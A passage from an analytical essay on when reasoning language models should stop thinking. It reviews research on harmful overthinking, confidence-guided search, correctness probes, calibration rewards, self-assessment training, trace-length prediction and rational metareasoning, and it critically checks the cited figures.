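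Caldarella and colleagues call it harmful overthinking when a model reaches the right answer but reasons on to a wrong one, and verbose overthinking when the extra reasoning leaves the right answer in place. They tested five models on six sets of questions about images. Harmful overthinking occurred on 3.9% to 23.3% of questions, with the lowest rate for DualMind-VLM on questions about diagrams and the highest for R1-VL on visual mathematics problems. One model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web, then changed its answer to herring, although it explained that herring would increase. Most of these reversals came from faulty logic or misreading the image, and few came from calculation errors.

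Text-only models also reached right answers and then lost them. Caldarella and colleagues report that Qwen3 did this on 22.1% of questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised its accuracy from 55.8% to 77.9%. The gain is also 22.1 points because such a stopping rule, which requires the answer key, changes the result only on those questions.

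Some of the 22.1% is probably luck. Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged about 125 steps, and a model that wavers between four options over 125 trial answers may well pick the right one by chance. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky answers should be more common in multiple-choice questions, whereas they found more harmful overthinking in free-form ones (24% against 11%). This is some evidence against luck, but the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty, and the comparison doesn't show how many of the correct multiple-choice answers were lucky. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, where guessing is much harder, the harmful rate was 33.3% for both text models. But all of Qwen3's percentages there are multiples of one-twelfth and all of InternS1's are multiples of one-eighteenth, so the results may come from as few as 12 problems for Qwen3 and 18 for InternS1.

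Reasoning also turns wrong answers into right ones, and overall it did this more often than the reverse. Qwen3 scored 37.0% on GPQA when it had to answer immediately and 55.8% after its full reasoning trace.

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used budget forcing to hold two models to 32 budgets, from 500 to 16,000 tokens, and compared each model's answers from one budget to the next. They report that on 60 AIME problems, R1-32B began to change more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right at about 7,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, they counted 142 changes from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong. At 16,000 tokens, the counts were 11 and 83.

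These counts can't be correct as described. The paper defines each one as a running total of all changes from that budget up to 16,000 tokens, so the totals should shrink as the starting budget rises, but the changes for the worse increase. Nor can they be changes at a single step, since 60 problems can't produce 173 changes. The reported accuracies also conflict with a turning point at 7,000 tokens:

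| Token budget | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Accuracy still rose between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, so more answers must have changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. R1-32B's decline after that amounts to about half a problem out of 60. On GPQA, its accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, or about five questions out of 198. These figures are good evidence that more reasoning eventually stops helping, but only weak evidence that it lowers accuracy.

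### Are long traces worse, or are the problems harder?

Budget forcing makes a model keep reasoning when it would have stopped, which could itself cause errors. Zhou and colleagues therefore let R1-32B choose its own length on 560 problems. It was right in 71.9% of traces under 4,000 tokens, 58.5% from 4,000 to 8,000, 51.0% from 8,000 to 12,000, and 44.7% of longer ones. They take the decline to confirm that overthinking occurs naturally.

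However, harder problems lead to both longer traces and more wrong answers, so accuracy would fall with length even if the extra reasoning never did any harm. Of the traces over 8,000 tokens, 78% were on problems from the two hardest levels. The paper's own appendix suggests that the model writes more when it is uncertain or the problem is difficult. The accuracies are also strangely low, averaging about 55%. Of the 560 problems, 500 come from MATH-500, where Huang and colleagues report 91.6% for a related model less than a quarter of the size.

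Comparing several traces of the same problem removes the effect of difficulty. Huang and colleagues cite two such comparisons. Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found that, among AIME 2025 problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, the longer response was more likely to be wrong in 72% of cases. Hassid and colleagues (2025) found that the shortest of QwQ-32B's responses were 2 percentage points more accurate than randomly chosen ones and used 31% fewer tokens. Length may still be a symptom of error, since a model that makes a mistake early may write more while correcting the mistake.

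The same problem affects one of the more alarming results in *Thinking Past the Answer*. Once a trace had reached the right answer, the probability that it was still right fell to about 0.2 after roughly 100 more steps. But a model that is confident in its answer will usually have stopped by then, so the traces that run this long are probably the ones that were already more likely to go wrong.

### When the question has a missing premise

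A model should also stop reasoning when it detects that a question lacks essential information. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Fan and colleagues (2025) on such questions. The models often identified the missing premise early, but their reasoning then looped through self-doubt and speculation about what the user meant. The survey gives no figures, but the pattern matches the AbstentionBench results.

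On this account, models monitor their reasoning successfully but fail to control it. That may be a little harsh, because a model can also briefly flag something as missing from a solvable problem, perhaps because it has misread a sentence. A model that stopped at every such flag would give up too often, so it has to determine how much weight to give each one. Training may not teach this, since rewarding a model for matching known answers does not reinforce reporting that a problem has no answer. Hu and colleagues also cite cases that are harder to excuse, in which researchers supplied a correct answer and the models discarded it and resumed reasoning.

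### Searching for traces that end sooner

Huang and colleagues nevertheless argue that models implicitly know when to stop, and that the usual way of generating text hides this. Their search follows several traces at once and keeps the ones in which the model has the most confidence. With four traces, it works like this:

1. For each of the four partial traces, the model lists the eight most probable next tokens. This gives 32 possible continuations.
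2. The search scores every continuation and keeps the best four.
3. If a continuation has just produced the end-of-thinking token, and that token ranks high enough among the eight, the search accepts the trace and ends. Otherwise it goes back to the first step.
4. The model writes its answer from the accepted trace.

The score is the average log-probability of all k tokens in the trace so far:

Φ = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ) / k

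Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, and so on. A token the model was certain of contributes 0, and less probable tokens contribute numbers further below 0. A trace that averages −0.2 (a typical token probability of about 82%) therefore ranks above one that averages −0.5 (about 61%). Because the score is an average, a trace's length alone doesn't lower its score.

Huang and colleagues tried this on 100 problems from MATH-500, using a 7-billion-parameter model and a limit of 10,000 tokens. They also tried a variant that scores each continuation by its latest token alone.

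| Method | End token must rank in | Accuracy | Thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | – | 0.84 | 3,126 |
| Search by average | top eight | 0.92 | 2,213 |
| Search by average | top four | 0.91 | 2,212 |
| Search by latest token | top eight | 0.79 | 1,712 |
| Search by latest token | top four | 0.89 | 2,176 |

The search can make it easier for a model to stop. In ordinary sampling, an end token with a 5% probability ends the trace one time in 20, but the search can accept it at once if it is among the top eight. This seems to have hurt the latest-token variant, which stopped soonest and did worst. With the average score, easier stopping probably doesn't explain the token savings, because a stricter requirement for stopping made almost no difference, and as the search widened, the end token came to rank first whenever it appeared.

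The gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving in tokens. The same model scores 91.6% on all of MATH-500 with a limit of 32,768 tokens, so ordinary sampling may have scored 0.84 partly because some traces reached their token limit. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because some advantage remained when Huang and colleagues raised it in a later experiment with smaller models. That experiment used SAGE, a version of the search that uses less computation and extends traces by whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens. On the same 100 problems, SAGE matched the original search's 0.92 with 2,234 thinking tokens.

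#### Training on the traces it finds

Running a search for every question takes a lot of computation, so Huang and colleagues used SAGE to train models that then reason without a search. They began with the group-based reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. For each problem, two of the eight attempts came from SAGE and the other six from ordinary sampling. The reward didn't depend on length, but training would favour SAGE's short attempts if they were right more often.

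| Model and problems | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-7B, MATH-500 | 91.6%, 3,871 tokens | 92.0%, 3,219 | 93.0%, 2,141 |
| DS-7B, AIME 2025 | 37.1%, 12,540 | 38.4%, 10,123 | 38.0%, 6,583 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 94.4%, 5,640 | 93.6%, 4,470 | 95.0%, 3,015 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.3%, 18,342 | 66.6%, 13,981 | 66.6%, 10,052 |

Responses became 45–48% shorter with little change in accuracy. Some of this came from training itself, since ordinary training also shortened responses. Both kinds of training penalised long traces by limiting the problem and response together to 9,216 tokens, well below the models' usual length on AIME. Because the limit was the same for both, SAGE's attempts account for the reduction beyond what ordinary training achieved.

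#### Does this mean the model knows when to stop?

The search compares the scores of several traces, which a model writing only one trace can't do. The 2,213 tokens also count only the trace that the search returned. Because the search followed four traces at once, the model processed roughly 8,900 tokens, nearly three times as many as ordinary sampling used.

The finding that the end token is already the most probable next token also weakens the claim. A model that always picks the most probable token would stop at the same place on that trace without any search, so the search seems to change which trace the model follows more than when it stops. The results support the narrower claim that a model's own probabilities help to pick out traces that are short and usually right.

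The trained models are better evidence because they write only one trace. After training, far fewer of their correct responses continued past the first right answer. The measure leaves out wrong responses, so a model that had merely learned to stop at its first answer would show the same improvement. But that habit should lower accuracy somewhat on problems where the first answer is often wrong, and the table shows little sign of this. Either the models can tell when an answer is good enough, or their checking after the first answer rarely helped.

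### Reading correctness during the trace

If a model could judge its current answer partway through a trace, its activations at that point should contain some sign of whether the answer is right. The probes in the previous section made their predictions before the trace began. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, each time a trace reached an intermediate answer, whether that answer was right. They split traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had another model label each answer right or wrong, and trained a small classifier on the activations at the end of each part.

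For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.84, and its predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 3 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues then stopped each trace at the first answer the probe rated at least 90% likely to be correct. Accuracy stayed at 88.6%, with 19% fewer tokens. A threshold of 85% cut tokens by 24% and lowered accuracy to 88.2%. The probe was detecting real differences between traces, since stopping every trace after the same number of answers gave 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a similar number of tokens.

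The MATH probe was less reliable on other kinds of problem. Its AUROC was 0.63 on logic puzzles, where even a probe trained on such puzzles reached only 0.67. On AIME problems, its predicted probabilities were off by 28 percentage points on average, so a threshold chosen on MATH would correspond to a quite different actual probability there.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but fail to use that information. But their classifier, like the earlier probes, had learned from thousands of labelled answers that the model didn't have. It may also have learned patterns that are visible in the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility with two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems. A probe applied to activations at the end of each trace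 reached an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used only 11 features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The activations improved on the text features, but by less than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful margin.

How much a probe adds also depends on when it reads the trace. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, the activations added little to comparisons across questions after controlling for difficulty, but they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question. The second comparison is closer to what a model needs to judge its own progress. Late readings may reflect a conclusion the model has already written down. In *Why2Speak*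 (2026), a probe for whether a model would act or abstain scored between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three-quarters of the trace, about the same as the text alone, and then jumped to 0.976 at the end.

#### Being settled and being right

A model could also sensibly stop once its answer is not going to change, even if it doesn't know whether that answer is right, because more reasoning would gain nothing. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict which of four options a model would finally choose. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probes could often predict this choice from the start. In 215 of 522 traces by DeepSeek-R1, the probe had at least 90% confidence in one option throughout. On the harder GPQA questions, the probes' accuracy started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

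When the probe stayed confident throughout a trace, the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation less than half as often per step than in other traces. Expressions of doubt therefore seem to have some connection with real uncertainty, even if models can learn them as a style. The connection was inconsistent from step to step, with doubt coming sometimes before a change in the probe's prediction and sometimes after it, depending on the model and the questions.

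Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and kept the same share of accuracy. The lost 3% includes answers the model would have corrected if it had kept reasoning. On a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in a wrong option, which would have been right in Python 2, rose to 90% as the model went through the choices. The model corrected itself at step 38, when it considered the difference between the versions, so stopping at 90% would have kept the mistake.

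#### Can the signal improve the reasoning?

A signal that a probe can read may play no part in the model's own decisions. *ChainSearch* (2026) tested this by pushing a model's activations in the direction associated with correct reasoning. This did not consistently improve the reasoning, even when the researchers optimised the direction to make correct answers more likely. Kumaran and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by altering its internal confidence, but only on questions of factual recall. We do not yet have similar evidence that models use a signal of correctness to decide when to end a long trace.

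Such a signal would not be enough either, because the value of continuing depends on whether the model can still correct a wrong answer. Subhnil and colleagues took traces that had ended in a wrong answer and restarted the model from successive points, usually 8 or 16 times at each. Some problems were too hard for the model from the beginning. In other traces, the model could still have recovered at every point tested. In a third group, it had a reasonable chance of succeeding until one step, after which it almost never did.

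At the end of the larger model's traces, the probe's estimated probability was at least 50% for 47% of the wrong answers that were still recoverable, 81% of those ruined by a single step, and about the same share of the hopeless ones. A rule that stopped when the probe was confident would therefore rightly stop on most of the hopeless problems, but it would also stop on most of the traces that the model could have rescued by going back to before its mistake. Going back would require knowing where the mistake was, and none of the individual probes located it more accurately than a rule that used only the trace's length to guess a point near the end.

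## Why are these self-estimates unreliable, and can training repair them?

At least four things could explain why a model misjudges its chances of solving a problem. A problem's difficulty changes with settings that the model can't see, and the model may go by what people find hard instead. When the model checks its answer, it may repeat its original mistakes. And training usually rewards right answers but not accurate estimates. The evidence is strongest for this last reason, which is also the easiest to address because researchers can change the reward.

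### Difficulty depends on the settings

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* that Qwen3-8B solved 10 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems when they made it skip its reasoning, and 22 when it reasoned in full. With about 4,000 tokens per problem, it solved 13 when they cut its reasoning off at a limit and 15 when they steered it towards shorter reasoning. Whether the model can solve a problem therefore depends on its reasoning budget.

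Whether a model can solve a problem also depends on what counts as success. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, gave models five attempts at each problem. They counted a mathematics problem as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. A model with a 30% chance of being right on any one attempt has an 83% chance of meeting the first criterion and a 16% chance of meeting the second.

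A model has no obvious way to look up its own settings. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models could estimate their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they pick tokens, but no more accurately than they could estimate another model's. They were probably inferring it from the text.

Still, shifting settings don't explain most of the overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues specified a single attempt, and every model they tested was overconfident, including those with no reasoning budget to vary. Uncertainty about settings should also make models underestimate themselves about as often as they overestimate themselves, but they overestimate themselves more often.

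### Cues about what people find hard

Models learn from text in which people describe what is easy and hard, so they could pick up a human scale of difficulty and apply it to themselves. Two earlier results fit this explanation. Lugoloobi and colleagues could read how hard a problem is for humans from a model's activations more accurately than how hard it is for the model, and several of the models Ackerman tested delegated numerical questions that they were good at.

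Misleading cues may explain why models rank problems badly, but they can only mislead a model that distinguishes between problems at all. Before any training in self-assessment, two small Qwen3 models that Yang and colleagues tested chose to attempt practically all of 722 programming problems, though their success rates on a single attempt were 56% and 68%. This looks more like a default to attempting every problem than a response to misleading cues.

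### Checking with the same model

A model that misreads a question while solving it may well misread it again while checking its answer. The evidence for this is indirect, and much of it comes from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025). The paper found that the probabilities a model gives to the tokens of its final answer are too high, because the reasoning trace has usually settled on that answer already. When a model assessed the same answer several times, its estimates mostly agreed, so averaging them improved calibration only slightly. When the model gave several different answers to one question on an unfamiliar task, its confidence in them tended to add up to more than 100%, although only one could be right.

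We would expect all of this if the check starts from the conclusion it is supposed to test. But if shared errors were the main problem, a different model should be the better judge, and *Generalized Correctness Models* found no consistent advantage from using one. It is still reasonable to suspect shared errors, but nobody has shown how much of the problem they cause.

### What an ordinary reward leaves out

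Suppose a model answers a question, states its confidence q, and has a true chance p of being right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is p, whatever q is. Training would therefore treat a stated confidence of 10% the same as one of 100%.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. Training with the ordinary reward raised its accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%, but its confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which means it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence, was 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that always reported 100% confidence would get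 the same scores, because its calibration error would be 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. The same was true on six tasks the model had not trained on, where its accuracy was 53.9% and its calibration error was 0.46.

The calibration error on HotpotQA was already 0.53 before training, so the ordinary reward didn't create the overconfidence. The error fell to 0.37 because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already too high. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that ordinary training makes overconfidence worse. That is true of the confidence they calculated from token probabilities, but on their five sets of mathematics problems, the calibration error of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372 as its accuracy rose. Discrimination got worse, with AUROC dropping from 0.609 to 0.532, so the model's stated confidence became an even poorer guide to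 which answers were right.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward by subtracting the squared gap between confidence and outcome. Write a = 1 for a right answer and a = 0 for a wrong one:

reward = a − (q − a)²

A right answer now earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The first happens with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so the expected reward is

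p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The model controls q, which affects the expected reward only through the term −(q − p)². This term is negative unless q equals p, so the expected reward is highest when the model states its true chance. If p is 0.6, saying 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and saying 1.0 earns 0.20. Small errors lower the reward very little, since saying 0.7 still earns 0.35.

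The point for a right answer removes the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence to avoid the penalty. If the penalty were the whole reward, an honest 60% answer would lose 0.24 on average, while a deliberate mistake would lose nothing. With the point included, the honest answer earns 0.36 on average and the deliberate mistake still earns 0. More generally, an answer with probability p of being right earns at most p² on average, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Not every penalty has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, another common way to score forecasts, the honest 60% answer would earn about −0.07 on average, so the deliberate mistake would score higher.

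| Test | Reward in training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | With penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other tasks | Ordinary | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other tasks | With penalty | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and more than halved it on the other tasks. But a model could reach zero calibration error on HotpotQA by reporting its average success rate, 62%, for every question. The average squared gap between confidence and outcome, which also reflects discrimination, fell from 0.37 to 0.21, and reporting 62% every time would have lowered it to about 0.24. So learning its average success rate would account for most of the improvement. The model also learned something about individual questions, but with an AUROC of 0.69, it still gives many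 failures higher confidence than successes.

The estimates also use extra tokens. The model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, and its responses averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 for the model trained with the ordinary reward. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, it used 113 tokens and its calibration error rose only to 0.09. Having the ordinarily trained model write such an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the change in reward evidently helped more than the extra reasoning.

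#### Does accurate confidence cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy when they used the combined reward on harder problems. Qwen3-8B solved 32.8% of AIME 2024 problems with it and 40.0% with the ordinary reward. They attribute the loss to a conflict during training. In an overconfident model, making right answers more likely also tends to raise confidence, while the penalty pushes confidence down. Damani and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because it shows what maximizes the reward but not whether training will reach that maximum.

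The conflict may matter less than the AIME result suggests. Across the five sets of problems, the model averaged 56.5% with the combined reward and 57.4% with the ordinary one. The combined reward did better on three sets and worse on the two small AIME sets.

Ma and colleagues' fix is to use the reward for correctness to train only the reasoning and answer tokens, and a separate reward to train only the tokens that state the confidence. The confidence target combines the result of that attempt with the share of the group's attempts that were right. If 5 of 8 attempts are right and both parts count equally, the target is about 81% after a right answer and 31% after a wrong one. This method gave an average accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error of 0.128, slightly better than the combined reward's 0.139.

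### Training the estimate before the attempt

All these models state their confidence after answering, too late to save tokens on the answer. Yang and colleagues trained models to decide beforehand whether to solve a problem or hand it to a stronger model. The model writes a short rationale and a decision, and earns +1 if the decision matches its record over five attempts and −1 if it doesn't.

They measured the decisions with macro F1, which scores each of the two choices on how often it was right when the model made it and how often the model made it when it should have. The scores for the two choices are then averaged, and a perfect model gets 1. Training raised the six models' scores from 0.49–0.74 to 0.75–0.89 in mathematics and from 0.42–0.55 to 0.57–0.69 in science, while their ability to solve problems stayed about the same. Training them to imitate the correct decisions, without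 a reward, did far more damage. Models that learned to output only the decision kept on average a third of their problem-solving ability in mathematics and a fifth in science.

The mathematics problems came from three sets of very different difficulty, so a model could do well just by recognising which set a problem came from. Yang and colleagues tested this by shuffling each model's decisions within each set. The real decisions scored 3 to 10 points higher (on a scale of 100) than the shuffled ones, so the models had learned to tell problems apart within a set. But training raised scores by 15 to 29 points in total, so much of the improvement had other sources.

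#### Do the gains carry over?

Some of the gains carry over to subjects the models weren't trained on. Training on science brought the two smallest models to 0.79 and 0.78 on mathematics, almost as high as training on mathematics itself. After training on mathematics, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 0.63 on science, compared with 0.67 after training on science, but the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 0.51, compared with 0.64. On the programming problems, which neither model had trained on, the best scores rose from 0.36 to 0.64 and from 0.41 to 0.63. However, the models still chose to attempt 83% to 92% of these problems and solved between 57% and 68% at the first try.

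Yang and colleagues also checked whether the decisions reflected the model's own ability or just how hard the problems were in general, by measuring how often another model, OLMoE, solved each programming problem. When the researchers controlled for OLMoE's success rate, the decisions still correlated with the model's own success rate at 0.22 to 0.32. The correlation with OLMoE's success rate was below 0.1 once they controlled for the model's own. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than Moran and Whiting found in models without such training. But OLMoE is only one model, and another might share more of Qwen's strengths and weaknesses, so comparing the decisions with the average success of many models would be a harder test.

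#### Rewarding a model for judging itself well

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, have a different target. Their models state a confidence for each sentence they write, and the confidence should match how consistently the model makes that claim when asked repeatedly. The model also predicts what share of its confidence statements will be close to this target. If a response does better than the average of its group, training multiplies its advantage over that average by

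1 + [1 − (predicted share − actual share)²]

A perfect prediction doubles the advantage, but predicting 90% when the actual share is 50% still multiplies it by 1.84. The bonus therefore rewards good self-judgement only slightly more than mediocre self-judgement.

Qwen3-8B nonetheless improved substantially. After training on 2,000 trivia questions, its score for matching confidence to consistency across ten sets of questions rose from 0.54 to 0.83 out of 1. After the same training without the multiplier, it scored 0.51. The multiplier helped mostly on unfamiliar tasks. It raised the score from 0.75 to 0.85 on the trivia set, but from 0.20 to 0.82 on a set about hallucinations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the multiplier made a smaller difference overall, raising the score from 0.77 to 0.84.

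But this reward also encourages high confidence in firm misconceptions. The training included smaller rewards for accuracy and for confidence that matches accuracy, which should limit the problem. Even so, Llama's consistency predicted correct answers somewhat less well with the multiplier than without it.

### Can a model foresee how long its trace will be?

To weigh the likely gain from reasoning against the computation it takes, a model would also need to know roughly how many tokens it will use. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a forecast in the activations of two Qwen models on 12 kinds of task. They trained small networks to predict the next few tokens, the final answer and the total length from the activations at each token of a reasoning trace.

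They found little foresight. In one task, the model must say whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list. The accuracy of the predicted answer stayed at chance while the model worked through the list, then jumped to over 90% only once it had counted the last digit. On simpler questions of knowledge and common sense, the activations contained some information about the answer from the start, but predictions based on them were less accurate than the answers the model gave when asked to respond immediately.

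Activations at the start of a trace also predicted its length poorly on most tasks. They did predict it for counting digits and for adding numbers in a list, but in those tasks the trace grows with the length of the list, which is visible in the prompt. When the model had to find out whether two points in a network were connected, the trace depended on the route between them rather than the size of the network, and the predictions failed.

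#### Two predictors that seem to do better

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Fuel Gauge* that the length of a reasoning trace can be predicted. Their small network uses a model's latest activations to estimate what fraction of the trace remains. The method then fits a straight line through these estimates, starting at 100%, and finds where the line reaches zero. For example, if 80% remains after 1,000 tokens, the trace is using up 20% per 1,000 tokens and should finish at about 5,000.

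On graduate-level science questions, its estimates for Qwen3-8B had an average error of 27%, compared with 50% for always guessing the average length. But the 27% covers estimates made at every step, including those near the end, when most of the trace already exists. At the first token, the method can't give an estimate, because a line through a single point could have any slope. The result shows that models carry a signal of how far along they are, which is different from knowing the length in advance.

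The signal seems to influence when models stop. Traces got longer when the researchers altered the activations to raise the gauge's reading, and shorter when they lowered it. However, the paper also describes trace length as a Bernoulli process, in which every token has the same chance of being the last. If that were literally true, the expected number of remaining tokens would never fall, and a gauge would have nothing to measure.

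Li and colleagues provide better evidence of a forecast made at the start. Their predictor also uses a model's activations, but it assigns probabilities to a range of possible remaining lengths. At the first token of the trace, its estimates were higher for harder problems in mathematics, its training domain, and in programming, which it wasn't trained on. The estimates also rose when the prompt asked for longer reasoning.

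These findings are compatible with Xu and colleagues' results, because a predictor can be right that hard problems take longer on average and still be far off on a particular one. Xu and colleagues trained on at most 4,000 problems per task, while Li and colleagues started from a set of 220,000, so training on more problems might improve the predictions. But no predictor that reads only the prompt could be exact, because models pick tokens partly at random and two attempts at the same problem may involve quite different reasoning.

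### How short can a trace be?

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for some problems, there is a limit to how far an idealised language model can shorten its reasoning. When this model writes its next token, it can use only a fixed-size summary and a fixed number of individual tokens from the text before any given point.

Suppose a model has to decide whether a string of n zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros. If its trace is too short, one can construct two strings that have different right answers but the same summary, and that differ only at positions the model doesn't attend to. The model then writes the same first token for both strings, and the construction ensures that every later token is the same too. It therefore gives both strings the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. Avoiding this error requires a trace whose length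 grows at least in proportion to n, written Ω(n).

Tomlinson and colleagues prove the same bound for two other problems. One is finding two numbers in a list that, together with the last number, add up to a multiple of a given number. The other is checking whether a route connects two points in a network, where the trace must grow with the number of connections in the network. Some tasks, however, need only a short trace even when the input is long. If each entry in a list points to another entry and the task is to follow k pointers, k tokens are enough however long the list is.

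Real models behave roughly as the theory predicts. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the three problems with linear bounds fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and its token use grew about linearly. But its traces were longer than necessary. With its hidden reasoning turned off and a limit of 200 words of visible working, it was still nearly perfect on the number and network problems at the largest size tested. Limits of 50 and 100 words were too low.

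So any fixed token budget will eventually be too small for such problems. This may even make part of a trace's length easier to predict, because a model could estimate the minimum from the size of the input. The bounds apply to the hardest inputs of each size, so a particular input may need less. The bounds also depend on the idealisation. In Tomlinson and colleagues' version, deciding whether a count is odd or even requires no reasoning trace, yet the models that Xu and colleagues tested did little better than chance on that task without one.

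## What would a rational decision to stop reasoning require?

A model that could accurately estimate its chance of success and the length of its reasoning trace would still need a rule for deciding when to stop. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed such a rule while working on game-playing programs in the late 1980s, and researchers still use their 1991 version. Their approach, called rational metareasoning, treats a piece of reasoning as an action like any other, worth taking only if the agent expects it to improve the final choice by enough to justify the time and computation it uses.

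### The value of one more piece of reasoning

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of a computation, or VOC, as

VOC(c, b) = E[ max E(U(a′) | b′) − max E(U(a) | b) ] − cost(c)

- b is the agent's belief state. For a model answering a question, it would include a probability for each candidate answer.
- a is an action, such as giving a particular answer or declining to answer. U(a) is the action's worth, and E(U(a) | b) is its expected worth given what the agent now believes. "Max" picks out the best action available.
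- c is a computation, such as another 1,000 tokens of reasoning. It leads to a new belief state b′, in which the best action a′ may be different.
- The outer E is an average. The agent can't know in advance which b′ it will reach, so it weights each possibility by its probability.
- cost(c) is the price of the computation, in the same units as U.

The agent should carry out the computation with the highest value and stop when no computation has a positive one.

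Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and every 1,000 tokens used subtracts 0.02, as in the first table. A model estimates that answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has a 30% chance. It could use 1,000 tokens to check A. There is an 80% chance that the check will support A and raise its probability to 77.5%, and a 20% chance that it will find a problem and lower A to 40%. If it finds a problem, the model would switch to B, which would then be at 60%. The chance of success after the check is 0.8 × 0.775 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.74. The net value of the check is 0.74 − 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.02, so the model should continue.

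The entire gain comes from cases where the check changes the model's answer. If a bad result lowered the probability of A only to 55%, the model would answer A either way, and its overall chance of success would stay at 70%. Spending 1,000 tokens on the check would make the model's confidence more informative but would not improve its answer.

Suppose that on a harder problem, the model's best answer has a 10% chance of being right, and another 1,000 tokens would raise this to 11%. The value of continuing is 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, so the model should stop. A rule that gave more reasoning to harder problems, or to answers with low model confidence, would get both decisions wrong. As in the first table, the decision depends on the expected gain, which neither difficulty nor confidence measures.

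In the formula, the expected gain from reasoning is never negative before subtracting the time and compute used, because an agent that updates its beliefs correctly changes its answer only when the new one is at least as likely to be right. Language models do not always update correctly, and sometimes reason from a right answer to a wrong one. A model that estimated the value of reasoning from its own beliefs would therefore tend to overestimate it, unless the estimate also accounted for how often its reasoning makes an answer worse.

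### Looking one step ahead

The formula also values a computation as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. If the first 1,000 tokens add nothing to the chance of success and the next 1,000 add 0.30, a model that looks only one step ahead would value the first 1,000 at 0 − 0.02 = −0.02 and stop, even though writing all 2,000 would have been worth 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26.

Reasoning sometimes helps only once it is complete. In Xu and colleagues' digit-counting task, the answer became predictable only after the model had counted the last digit, so a one-step rule would have stopped the model before it counted the first.

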